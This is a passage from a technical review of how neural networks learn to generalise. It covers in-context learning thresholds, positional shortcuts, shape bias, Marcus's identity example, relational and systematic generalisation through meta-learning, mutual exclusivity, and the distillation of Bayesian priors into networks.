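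In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it generalises. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight weights, $w$. Each input $x$ was a list of eight numbers, and the output was $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. A sequence contained up to 16 input-output pairs from one task. The researchers trained transformers on between a few tasks and about a million, and tested them on tasks with new weights.

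Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, doing almost perfectly on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of the generalising predictor, which here is a standard statistical method called ridge regression. Giving the networks more sequences per task, without adding tasks, made them more like the memorising predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it.

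This conflicts with the simplest reading of Ortega and colleagues' theory, under which fully successful training should end in the memorising predictor, because that predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The networks above the threshold had a higher training loss, which is why they could solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues built a blurred version of the memorising predictor, with the amount of blur chosen to suit new tasks. The transformers still beat it, so they had not merely stored the training tasks imprecisely.

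A threshold of about 20,000 tasks is low considering how many different tasks eight weights can define. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights, to 16 and then to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all possibilities grows exponentially with the number of weights.

### Why a network would generalise first and memorise later

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and the fading with one trade-off. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. The generalising predictor is simple, and its size does not depend on how many tasks there are. If networks favour simple solutions and give them up only as evidence against them accumulates, the preference for memorising after $N$ training steps should be

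$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = g\,N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, and $g$ and $a$ are constants that depend on how the network learns. Early in training $N$ is small, the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later the first term overtakes it. Memorising starts to win when

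$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{g\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

More tasks raise $\Delta K$, because there is more to store, and reduce $\Delta L$, because the finite list comes closer to covering all possible tasks. Since $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1, which amplifies both changes. If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple $N^*$.

With three constants fitted to each setting, this formula very closely predicted the transformers' outputs in three kinds of task, including in training runs not used for fitting. The time at which the transformers shifted from generalising to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, although the last two measured points deviated from the prediction. The weakest part is the measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues used the compressed size of each predictor's code and data,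 which may be a poor guide to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

Studies disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained networks for up to two million steps, and those above the threshold moved steadily closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, which would mean that the threshold partly depends on when training stops. They acknowledge that the drift could take practically forever once memorising and ridge regression give nearly the same answers.

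Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds, which may resolve some of this. Their sequences came from Markov chains, in which the next of ten possible states depends only on the current one. A task was a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The two-layer transformers went one of three ways, depending on the number of chains in the training set:

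- Below the first threshold, they memorised the chains and never learned to handle new ones well.
- Between the thresholds, they generalised to new chains for a while and then switched to memorising.
- Above the second threshold, they appeared to go on generalising indefinitely.

The researchers then traced which parts of the network produced its predictions. The generalising networks used an induction head to look up earlier occurrences of the current state, then averaged over what had followed. The memorising networks used a different circuit that summarised the whole sequence to identify the chain and then retrieved that chain's stored table.

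On their account, the first threshold comes from a race between these circuits. The time needed to build the induction head does not depend on the number of chains, so with few chains the memorising circuit forms first. The second threshold is a limit on storage, beyond which the network cannot reliably encode the chains. Just below this limit, the time the network spends generalising before it switches to memorisation grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance makes that time about four times as long. The second threshold is extrapolated from this pattern, since no experiment can show that a network will never switch.

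A storage limit should rise with the size of the network. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found that a small transformer needed more tasks before it generalised when they enlarged it, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with networks with longer lists holding on to in-context learning better. This may be because the memorising solution ignores the context in the Omniglot sequences, but uses it to identify a known task in the other studies.

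### When position gives the answer away

Besides memorising, a network can learn a positional shortcut instead of an induction head. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a "trigger" item appears twice and the network has to predict that the second trigger will be followed by the same item as the first. Their training sequences always had as many irrelevant items before the first trigger as between the two triggers. With three irrelevant items in each stretch, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A network can then ignore the triggers and learn to copy the item at position 5 when it reaches position 9. This works perfectly in training but fails when the two stretches differ in length.

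Variety in length is what weakens the shortcut. If the length $\ell$ of the stretches varies between sequences, with probability $q_\ell$, the shortcut needs a separate rule for each length, while the induction head uses the same rule every time. Kawata and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that the outcome depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

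which compares the strongest single positional rule with the signal for the induction head. If every stretch has length 3, $R$ is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely, it is 0.27. The network learns the induction head when $R$ is below a threshold, and the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because the triggers share the signal between them.

So more kinds of item make in-context learning harder to acquire here, whereas more categories made it easier in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because in-context learning competes with a different shortcut in each case. Memorising labels gets harder as categories are added, but a rule about positions doesn't depend on the number of triggers. The kind of variety that helps therefore depends on which shortcut the model could learn instead.

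The proof covers only one large training step for each of the network's two sets of weights, and the network's input already includes the identity of each previous item, which replaces the first half of an induction head. But three-layer transformers with standard training behaved similarly, with a more gradual change from one solution to the other. Longer stretches also lower $R$, but they take more computation, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly in longer contexts.

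### A network that learned the nouns but not the rule

Omniglot characters have no colour, so the tests by Chan and colleagues could not show whether a sequence model learns that names go with shape. Cacioli tested this with training sentences of the form "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives stood for a shape, a colour and a texture. Every blicket had the same shape word, but its colour and texture words varied. There were 32 such nouns, each with 12 to 16 different objects, and ten possible words for each property. Cacioli trained transformers of three sizes to predict the next word.

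For trained nouns, every network preferred the right shape word to a wrong one in 100% of trials. For new nouns, the networks chose the right word 51% to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Cacioli concludes that learning to predict sequences produced knowledge of particular categories but no overhypothesis.

The main test cannot support that conclusion, because the network had to choose which of two shape words goes with a noun it had never seen, without any example of the noun's use. Knowing that all zulls have the same shape does not reveal which shape it is. Without an example, the hierarchical Bayesian model would also have to guess, and so would the toddlers whom Smith and colleagues trained. In their own tests, the toddlers always saw an example first.

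In Cacioli's follow-up experiment, transformers read a sentence such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" and then had to predict the shape word for another zull. If the ten shapes are equally common, the Bayesian model, with the very low $\alpha$ that it inferred from these sentences, would give "sallo" a probability of over 99%. In the transformers, the example improved the correct word's average rank only from 5.65 to 4.28, and the rank improved nearly as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had made the transformers slightly more likely to repeat a word they had just read, but they had learned almost nothing about the shape of zulls.

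This is much better evidence of failure, but the cause may be quite specific. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each word and adjusts it during training. The new nouns never occurred in training, so their lists never changed. Cacioli found that the networks' internal descriptions of different new nouns were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.73 for trained nouns. A network that cannot tell a zull from other new nouns cannot learn something that applies only to zulls. When Cacioli gave the new nouns lists from trained nouns, the similarity fell to about 0.73.

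Chan and colleagues avoided this problem because their new categories were drawings of characters. An image encoder trained on other characters gives a new character its own representation, and the labels 0 and 1 had already appeared in training. Feinman and Lake's small network avoided it similarly, by representing every shape as a pattern over the same 20 units.

The training sentences also lacked much of what encourages in-context learning. With only 32 nouns, all common and each with one fixed shape, a network can easily store all the pairings, and Chan and colleagues found that even 100 categories gave weaker in-context learning than 1,600. The sentence patterns were few and regular, which Cacioli acknowledges may have favoured shortcuts of the kind that Kawata and colleagues describe. In one version of the experiment, some nouns went with texture instead of shape. The networks gave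 the correct completion for these nouns 98% to 100% of the time when given the usual sentence pattern, but only 14% to 24% of the time when given the noun alone.

Even on trained nouns, the networks scored perfectly only when choosing between two words. When the networks in the main condition could produce any word, one of the five training runs gave the right shape word for 66% of the trained nouns, and the other four never did. A simple classifier could read the right shape from the networks' internal activity 99% of the time, so they had stored the pairings but mostly did not use them when writing freely.

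A fairer test would combine the conditions that worked for Chan and colleagues with a regularity like Cacioli's. It would use hundreds or thousands of nouns, most of them rare and repeated within a passage, and would spell new nouns with familiar syllables so that the network could tell them apart. An example would come before each question, and the network would succeed if it carried over the shape word but not the colour word.

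## Transferring relations and rules to new items

A network with a shape bias has learned which feature to compare. A relation such as "the same as" is harder to learn because it can hold between two arches or between two cubes, and no feature of either object alone determines whether it does. Rules are similar. Someone who knows what "twice" means can apply it to any action, including one whose name they have just learned.

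### Marcus's identity example

Gary Marcus argued in a 1998 paper, *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, and in the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that networks trained in the usual way do not extend rules such as the identity function beyond the kind of item they trained on. The identity function, his main example, gives an output that is the same as its input. Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number, and has to reproduce whatever number it receives. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, such as 0010, 0100 and 1010, and is then tested on 1111. People who see the same examples usually answer 1111, but Marcus's networks answered 1110.

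The learning rule explains the error. In the simplest version, without hidden units, each training step changes the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_j - o_j)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $o_j$ the network's output, $t_j$ the right answer and $\eta$ the step size. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never change. The last output should always be 0, so training strengthens whatever keeps it off. Learning to copy the first three digits changes only the weights that lead to the first three outputs and does nothing for the fourth. A hidden layer lets the outputs share features, but the final weights into the fourth output still learn only to keep it off.

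Marcus distinguished new items inside the space of the training examples from new items outside it. For a network trained only on even numbers, an even number left out of training is inside the space because each of its digits has already appeared in that position, while an odd number is outside because its last digit has not. By this standard, the new shapes given to Feinman and Lake's small network were inside the space, and the invented nouns that Cacioli's transformers could not tell apart were outside it.

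A network could copy with four strong connections, each from one input to the matching output. Marcus claimed only that gradient descent does not find those connections from examples like these.

Arguably, the network made no mistake and only lacks a bias towards copying, since "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the training examples as well as "copy everything" does. Marcus's point was that people have this bias, but people have also spent years copying things, while his networks had never copied anything before. The example shows that ordinary training on one problem does not supply the bias, but it does not show whether training on many problems would.

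### Ranks, exceptions and new pairs

Relations between familiar items are easier. In transitive inference, a classic test of people and animals, the learner finds out that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down a list, and then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, worked out when a simple network learns the order and when it only memorises the pairs.

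Their network is very wide, its first layer keeps random weights, and only the last layer learns. All the items are equally unlike each other. The similarity between two pairs of items therefore depends only on whether the pairs are identical, share one item in the same place, or share nothing. Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how far the first layer represents a pair as a single unit instead of as two separate items, and let $\rho$ be the strength of a penalty on large weights. If $f$ is positive when item $j$ should beat item $k$, the trained network's outputs are

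$$f_{jk} = r_j - r_k \quad \text{(new pairs)}, \qquad f_{jk} = m\,y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k) \quad \text{(trained pairs)},$$

with

$$m = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \rho}.$$

Here $y_{jk}$ is the training answer, 1 or −1, and $r_j$ is the rank that the network has in effect assigned to item $j$. Ranks emerge because learning that B beats C raises B's score and lowers C's in every pair that contains either item. The other term is memory for particular pairs. An ordinary network of this kind has a $\gamma$ of about 0.15. With no penalty, $m$ is 1 and the network reproduces every training answer exactly. With $\rho = 0.1$, $m$ is 0.6.

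Real orderings often have exceptions, so Cheng and Lippl added one. In a list from A to I, the network also learned that F beats D, although D beats E and E beats F. Ranks alone cannot represent this loop, because the rank differences $r_D - r_E$, $r_E - r_F$ and $r_F - r_D$ always sum to zero, while the training answers require each to be 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the best the network can do is rank D, E and F equally, so it gets the loop wrong but orders everything else correctly. At $\gamma = 1$ it memorises the loop but does not generalise at all.

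In between, it can do both, but it is prone to a mistake it would never make without the exception. The ranks inside the loop tend to run backwards, which distorts the ranks on either side, so the network may predict that G beats C. A stronger weight penalty makes this mistake more likely, so such penalties do not always aid generalisation, even though they helped Feinman and Lake's networks acquire a shape bias.

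Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models on invented rankings, for example of made-up sports teams. The models generalised well to new pairs when the ranking had no exception. When a ranking included an exception, they mostly ordered pairs on the same side of the loop correctly, but their answers for pairs on opposite sides were erratic and sometimes consistently wrong. In one model, where only the last layer was adjusted, strengthening the penalty eventually reversed the comparison of C with G, as the theory predicts.

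All the items in these tests had appeared in training, and only the pairings were new. For new items, the assumption about similarity leads to a general version of Marcus's point. The output of such a network for a pair $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pairs,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i).$$

If items X and Y are both unfamiliar, the pairs (X, X) and (X, Y) share nothing with any training pair. Every similarity in the sum is therefore the same for both pairs, and so is the output. The network cannot distinguish matching from non-matching pairs of unfamiliar items, however many pairs it trained on.

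A network can overcome this problem if the new items partly resemble the old ones, as pictures usually do, or if training changes the features themselves.

### Same or different

Convolutional networks have done poorly at judging whether two shapes in a picture are the same. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers in which networks learned the task for the kinds of shape in their training pictures but did much worse with other kinds. Even ResNets first trained on more than a million photographs failed in this way.

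Gupta and colleagues used ten sets of pictures, each with its own kind of shape, such as regular polygons, irregular polygons, arrows or shapes in random colours. The task was always to judge whether the two shapes in a picture were the same. The team trained small convolutional networks with two, four or six convolutional layers, either conventionally or with MAML, which looks for starting weights that need only a small change for each new task. Every set supplied 1,000 episodes, each with four to ten labelled pictures and three queries. The conventional networks trained on the same pictures, with the episodes joined into one list.

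After conventional training, the networks scored about 50%, which is chance level, on nearly all ten sets, even though the test pictures showed kinds of shape seen in training. The main exceptions were two sets made of straight lines and right angles, on which the two-layer network scored 99% and 80%. After meta-training, the two-layer network was still at chance on most sets, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all of them.

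In the more demanding test, Gupta and colleagues meta-trained a six-layer network on nine of the ten sets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each set. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven sets. It was lower on arrows, lines and a set called "scrambled", which had also been the hardest for the ResNets. Accuracy was lowest on lines, but still reliably above chance, whereas two large ResNets had performed at chance there.

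This use of meta-learning is unusual, because the right answer does not change from episode to episode. Memorising permanent labels ruined the networks of Yin and colleagues, but here a network that ignored the labelled examples and simply detected sameness would have found the ideal solution. The benefit must come from how MAML changes the weights. If $L_S$ is the loss on an episode's labelled pictures and $L_Q$ the loss on its queries, the loss after a small step of size $\eta$ is approximately

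$$L_Q(w - \eta\nabla L_S) \approx L_Q(w) - \eta\,\nabla L_Q \cdot \nabla L_S.$$

The last term favours weights for which a change that helps with some pictures also helps with others. Gupta and colleagues similarly explain that the angles of one particular shape rarely help with the next picture, whereas sameness always does. But the labelled pictures and the queries in an episode show the same kind of shape, so the term encourages transfer within one kind. Transfer to a new kind probably also depends on training with a mixture of nine kinds.

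The comparison with conventional training is weaker than the one between kinds of shape. A network that guesses on its own training tasks has failed to learn the relation, rather than learned it too narrowly, and the networks in the 2022 study did not fail in this way. The two methods also used different step sizes, 0.001 for conventional training and 0.0001 for MAML's outer loop, and conventional training might have done better with a smaller one. MAML also normally adjusts to a few labelled pictures before it answers, so the meta-trained network may have had some practice with the tenth kind of shape. Still, a small network reached about 95% on unfamiliar kinds of shape, which is evidence against the view that such networks cannot learn the relation. Gupta and colleagues also point out that some large vision transformers learn it after ordinary training on photographs, so meta-learning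 is not the only way to learn it.

### A new language in every episode

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader objection to neural networks. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", a property of thought they called systematicity. They argued that a system that builds sentences out of symbols has this property automatically, and that a network that learns associations does not.

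Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on invented languages. In one of them, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions. "Fep" gives three copies of the circle before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The functions combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

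Each of the 100,000 training episodes had its own language. In one episode "dax" might mean yellow, and in another it might name a function that no earlier language contained. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. In each episode it received 14 instructions with their answers and had to answer new ones from the same language. The changing meanings served the same purpose as reshuffled labels. The network's weights stayed fixed at test.

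Twenty-five people learned the language above from the same 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new instructions. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so using it with a function was new. Lake and Baroni had kept this language out of the network's training. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer. The table describes answers sampled according to those probabilities, using the network from the most accurate of ten training runs.

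| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The match in the first row was built in during training, when Lake and Baroni gave the network the correct answer only 80% of the time, to approximate people's accuracy, and otherwise a wrong answer of one of the two kinds people gave. They also excluded five participants who failed attention checks, and dropped answers from people who had not mastered the examples. The network tended to do worse on the instructions that people did worse on, which is better evidence of a likeness, though the correlation of 0.79 is across only ten instructions. A symbolic model that had the right grammar and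 made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as this network.

When the network gave its single most probable answer, the best run was right every time, and the average over all ten runs was 92.9%. An identical transformer trained only on the 14 examples, without other languages, got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs, so the ability came from the episodes rather than the architecture.

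As of 2023, training on text had not reliably taught language models to apply rules to new items. GPT-4, the strongest model Lake and Baroni could test that year, scored 58% when the examples and questions were ordered from short to long, and 14% when they were in random order. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

Lake and Baroni also took two existing tests of translation into formal commands and shuffled word meanings between episodes. In one test, a network learns the word "jump" in isolation and then has to translate instructions such as "jump around right twice". Networks got 99% of these wrong after ordinary training and 0.2% wrong after meta-training. But meta-trained networks failed every time on instructions that needed longer answers than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure.

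These experiments are not quite Marcus's test, because the network has a fixed set of eight words and six colours. A "new" word is one of the eight with a new meaning, and the network cannot take in a ninth word or produce a seventh colour. Lake and Baroni suggest that a mechanism for pointing at items in the examples could overcome the limit on colours.

### Does the objection survive?

Two groups have since looked for failures. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the released version of the network trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the language that people had learned, generated 100 new instructions, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the instructions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some,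 and 25 under none.

The network could handle "B surround B after B thrice", but it answered "A surround B after B thrice" correctly only 46% of the time. Here B is the word that had appeared only by itself, and "surround", "after" and "thrice" stand for "blicket", "kiki" and "fep". Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause, and shuffling them raised the score to 64%. Accepting a second possible reading of the instruction raises the two scores to 70% and 86%. Accuracy also depended on B's colour, which should make no difference. In the fixed order, it was 62% when B was green and 16% when B was yellow.

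In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the network to 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's validation episodes, then changed one aspect of the task at a time. They found similar limits in the three released versions. The table gives their results for the transformer.

| What was new | Accuracy |
|---|---|
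| A function made by combining familiar parts in a new way | 95% |
| A function that outputs one of its arguments once | 0% |
| An instruction of eight words, the longest in training | 64.5% |
| An instruction of nine words | 16.3% |
| A phrase that applies two familiar functions in the order f, g, f | 0% |

The first row explains why Lake and Baroni reported over 99% accuracy on 26 functions that never occurred in training, while Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy fell, often below 50%. Each of Lake and Baroni's functions rearranged one or two arguments into a pattern of eight circles. The network had seen many such patterns and could fill a familiar kind of pattern with new contents. Willkomm and colleagues changed something that all the training languages had in common, such as the position of the function word.

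The second row is a new version of Marcus's identity function. Every function in training produced between two and eight circles, so the network had never practised anything like a word meaning "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas found the same failure, and their network also could not repeat a circle nine times. When they retrained it without functions that produced four circles, it could not reliably repeat a circle four times, although it had practised three and five. The cause differs from that in Marcus's example because the circles were familiar and only the length of the output was new.

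Lake and Baroni had anticipated part of this. They wrote that the method works when a new episode is of the same kind as the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone does not enable a standard network to generalise to other kinds. Irie and Lake (2024) repeat the point in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* and suggest training larger networks on more varied problems.

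The failure in the last row of the table is more damaging, because nothing in that test lies outside the training range. The network had examples of both functions, one that reversed its arguments and one that kept their order. It reproduced all the examples, and when Willkomm and colleagues tested the inner and outer parts of the phrase separately, it answered them correctly 98.8% of the time. But it never answered the whole phrase correctly, and most of its answers were what f, f, f would have produced. The researchers conclude that the network recombines patterns it has practised and does not work out rules. They leave open whether a wider range of training languages would remove the failure or only shift it to other cases.

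Neither group tested people on its new instructions. People got about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original instructions wrong, so they might also do badly on some of the new ones. But it is hard to imagine someone who understands both halves of a phrase and can see the examples getting the whole phrase wrong every time.

Some critics would not be satisfied even if a network answered perfectly. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but asked why all human minds do. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences, which say that *a* or *b* stands in some relation to *a* or *b*. A list of the four would reproduce the language perfectly, but it would not explain why nobody knows just three of them. A symbolic system explains this, because if it can build one of the sentences, it can build the others. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit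 that one could design a symbolic system that blocks some combinations, so they claim only that symbolic systems are systematic by default.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a learning method that reliably produced such networks would. This seems the fairer standard, and meta-learning does not yet meet it. If it did, the explanation for human systematicity would be that everyone gets the right practice. Lake and Baroni think this is broadly plausible, since children get better at learning and combining words as they grow, but they say their own training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood.

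### A new word for a new thing

If children are shown a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and asked for the "dax", most hand over the gadget, because they already have a name for the cup. This preference for giving new words to unnamed things is called mutual exclusivity. It depends on a relation between the new word and everything that already has a name, so the gadget's own features could not produce it.

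Kanishk Gandhi and Brenden Lake showed in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2020) that standard networks lack this bias and that ordinary training gives them the opposite one. The reason is visible in the gradient. Suppose a network receives a word and gives each object $k$ a probability $p_k$, which depends partly on an adjustable constant $b_k$. One training step changes the constant by

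$$\Delta b_k = \eta\,(t_k - p_k),$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the right object and 0 for the others. An object without a name is never the right answer, so its constant falls at every step. When a new word arrives, the weights from its input unit are still at their small random starting values, and the constants largely decide the outcome. If there are nine named objects and the constant of the unnamed one has ended up 3 below theirs, the network picks the unnamed object about 0.6% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. More training makes this worse, because it teaches the network that the gadget is never the answer.

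Training episodes can teach a network to expect different words to have different meanings. In each of Lake and Baroni's training languages, every colour word meant a different colour, so a word without an example could not mean a colour already assigned to another word. One version of their network was also trained on the guesses of 29 people who interpreted seven invented instructions without any examples, and 27 of those people gave every instruction a different meaning.

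Lake and Baroni tested that version against 22 new participants. When told that "dax" meant one colour and given only that colour and one other to choose from, 18 of the 22 said "zup" meant the other colour. Participants were less inclined to do this when the examples included words that shared a meaning, or when there were six colours instead of two. Across all such trials, 68% of their answers followed mutual exclusivity, compared with 98% of the network's. The network had learned the bias but applied it even when there was evidence against it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network's input didn't include how many colours were available. A network trained directly on these participants' answers, with that information included, matched their 68% almost exactly, but it was reproducing answers it had already seen.

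## How networks that learn to learn compare with symbolic models

A symbolic model with the right grammar predicted people's answers about as well as Lake and Baroni's network did. Toddlers' choices do not favour one kind of model over the other, since the hierarchical Bayesian model and Colunga and Smith's network both extend names for solid things by shape, as toddlers do. The two kinds of model differ in what they need before they can generalise and in what their success would explain.

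### What each kind of model needs

| | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Network that learns names | Network that trains on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience that produces a bias | 8 objects, taken in once | 12 objects or 48 pictures, each repeated hundreds of times | usually thousands of episodes |
| Supplied in advance | dimensions, possible hypotheses, a simple prior over them | architecture, training set | architecture, task distribution |
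| Can start from raw images | no | yes | yes |
| Structured knowledge | can include family trees and grammars | nothing explicit | nothing explicit, but it can practise using rules |
| What it explains | which conclusions the evidence supports | how a mechanism could reach them | both, if it approximates a Bayesian learner |

The Bayesian model learns more from each example partly because it is given the dimensions and the range of hypotheses, whereas Feinman and Lake's image network started from pixels. Comparing eight objects with 48 pictures therefore exaggerates how much more efficiently the Bayesian model learns.

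Symbolic models have a clearer advantage with structured knowledge. A model that contains a tree of categories can apply anything it learns about birds to robins, and one that contains a grammar can apply it to phrases of any length. The meta-trained network that Willkomm and colleagues tested was trained on many grammars but never got a phrase of the form f, g, f right. But searching through trees and grammars is slow, so symbolic models have mostly been limited to small problems.

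The last row of the table follows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. Griffiths et al. (2024) place Bayesian models and neural networks at different levels of this kind and consider them complementary. For example, a Bayesian model can show that "dax" probably means things of that shape, given the names a child already knows, and a network can show how simple units might arrive at that guess.

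In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose replacing Bayesian models with meta-trained networks, which can approximate Bayesian prediction, and adding memory limits or brain-inspired features to the networks. In one study they review, a network with a single hidden unit reproduced several human errors, including the tendency to ignore how common something is in general. However, the network's assumptions are not written in a formula that researchers can inspect, and changing one means retraining the network from scratch.

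### Copying a symbolic model's bias into a network

If a network can approximate a symbolic model, researchers should be able to give it that model's prior. The procedure, called distillation, has three steps:

1. Write down a symbolic model whose prior makes some categories more probable than others.
2. Draw thousands of categories from that prior and turn each into an episode.
3. Meta-train a network on the episodes, then test whether it learns new categories as the symbolic model predicts.

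Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to learn categories defined by logical rules. The objects had four features with two possible values each, giving 16 objects, and a typical rule was "feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1". The rules came from Rational Rules, a Bayesian model that Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. Its grammar generates rules at random, and short rules come up more often than long ones. The researchers drew 10,000 rules, gave the network up to 20 labelled objects for each, and scored it on all 16. They trained it with MAML, which learns a set of starting weights.

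They then compared the network with people in several classic experiments. In one, learners saw nine of the 16 objects sorted into categories A and B, then sorted all 16 themselves. A simple rule, that objects with a 0 for feature 1 belong to A, gets seven of the nine right, but a rule that gets all nine right is more complicated. Rational Rules accounted for 98% of the variation in people's answers and the meta-trained network for 95%. The same network with random starting weights accounted for none, because it gave every object a 52% chance of belonging to A.

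The network did much worse in another experiment, where an object belonged to A if features 3 and 4 had the same value. After practice, people put new objects in A 65% of the time if they fitted the rule and 32% of the time if they didn't. Rational Rules gave 56% and 44%. The network gave 29% and 65%, favouring the wrong category for all eight new objects. Its overall fit to people was still 0.56, where 1 is perfect, because it had learned the eight training objects almost perfectly. It probably relied on features 1 and 2, which usually had the value 1 in category A.

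Marinescu and colleagues suspect that the network was trained on too few rules like this one, which is long and therefore improbable under the prior. If a rule comes up on average once in 100,000 draws, a set of 10,000 draws has less than a one in ten chance of containing it, so the network will probably never be trained on it. The symbolic model can still learn the rule, because it gives some probability to every rule its grammar can build, and strong evidence can outweigh a low prior.

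### From logical rules to English

McCoy and Griffiths (2023) had already tried distillation on language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They compared their networks with a symbolic learner from Yang and Piantadosi (2022), *One model for the learning of language*, which searches for a short program that would generate the strings it has seen. From "a", "aa" and "aaa", for example, it infers that any number of a's is allowed. A set of strings defined by a rule like this is called a formal language.

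They could not distil that learner's own prior, because 94.4% of the 10,000 languages they drew from it contained only one string. A prior that is good for weighing hypotheses can evidently still generate almost no useful training data. They instead wrote a new prior from a few operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one, and drew 25,000 languages from it. They then meta-trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol in each language and tested it on 56 languages left out of the meta-training.

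On these languages, the meta-trained LSTM learned from about as few examples as the symbolic learner, while an ordinary LSTM needed roughly ten times as many. The meta-trained LSTM was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the symbolic learner took between one minute and seven days. Because the meta-trained LSTM and the symbolic learner had different priors, the result shows that distillation can produce a similarly efficient learner, but not that it reproduced the symbolic learner itself.

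McCoy and Griffiths also trained the LSTM on data that the symbolic learner could not handle, 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is in effect choosing between each time. With all the data, distillation lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data, distillation lowered it from 57.4 to 51.2. Grammar improved most clearly on sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room", which use the kind of repetition that the network had learned from the formal languages.

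### Whether the network received a prior

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that MAML supplies a good starting point but not a prior. When the network goes on to learn a new language, its loss contains only prediction errors, with no term that favours simple languages.

A case with one weight shows what is at stake. Suppose the weight starts at $w_0$ and the new examples alone favour the value $d$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(w-d)^2$. Each step of gradient descent removes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance, so after $k$ steps

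$$w_k = d + (1-\eta)^k\,(w_0 - d).$$

A Bayesian learner with a bell-shaped prior centred on $w_0$ would also settle between $w_0$ and $d$, so stopping training early has the same effect as having a prior. But the network's prior loses influence with further training on the same evidence, whereas a Bayesian prior loses influence only with more evidence. If $\eta$ is 0.1, 35% of the distance between $w_0$ and $d$ is left after ten steps and only 0.5% after 50.

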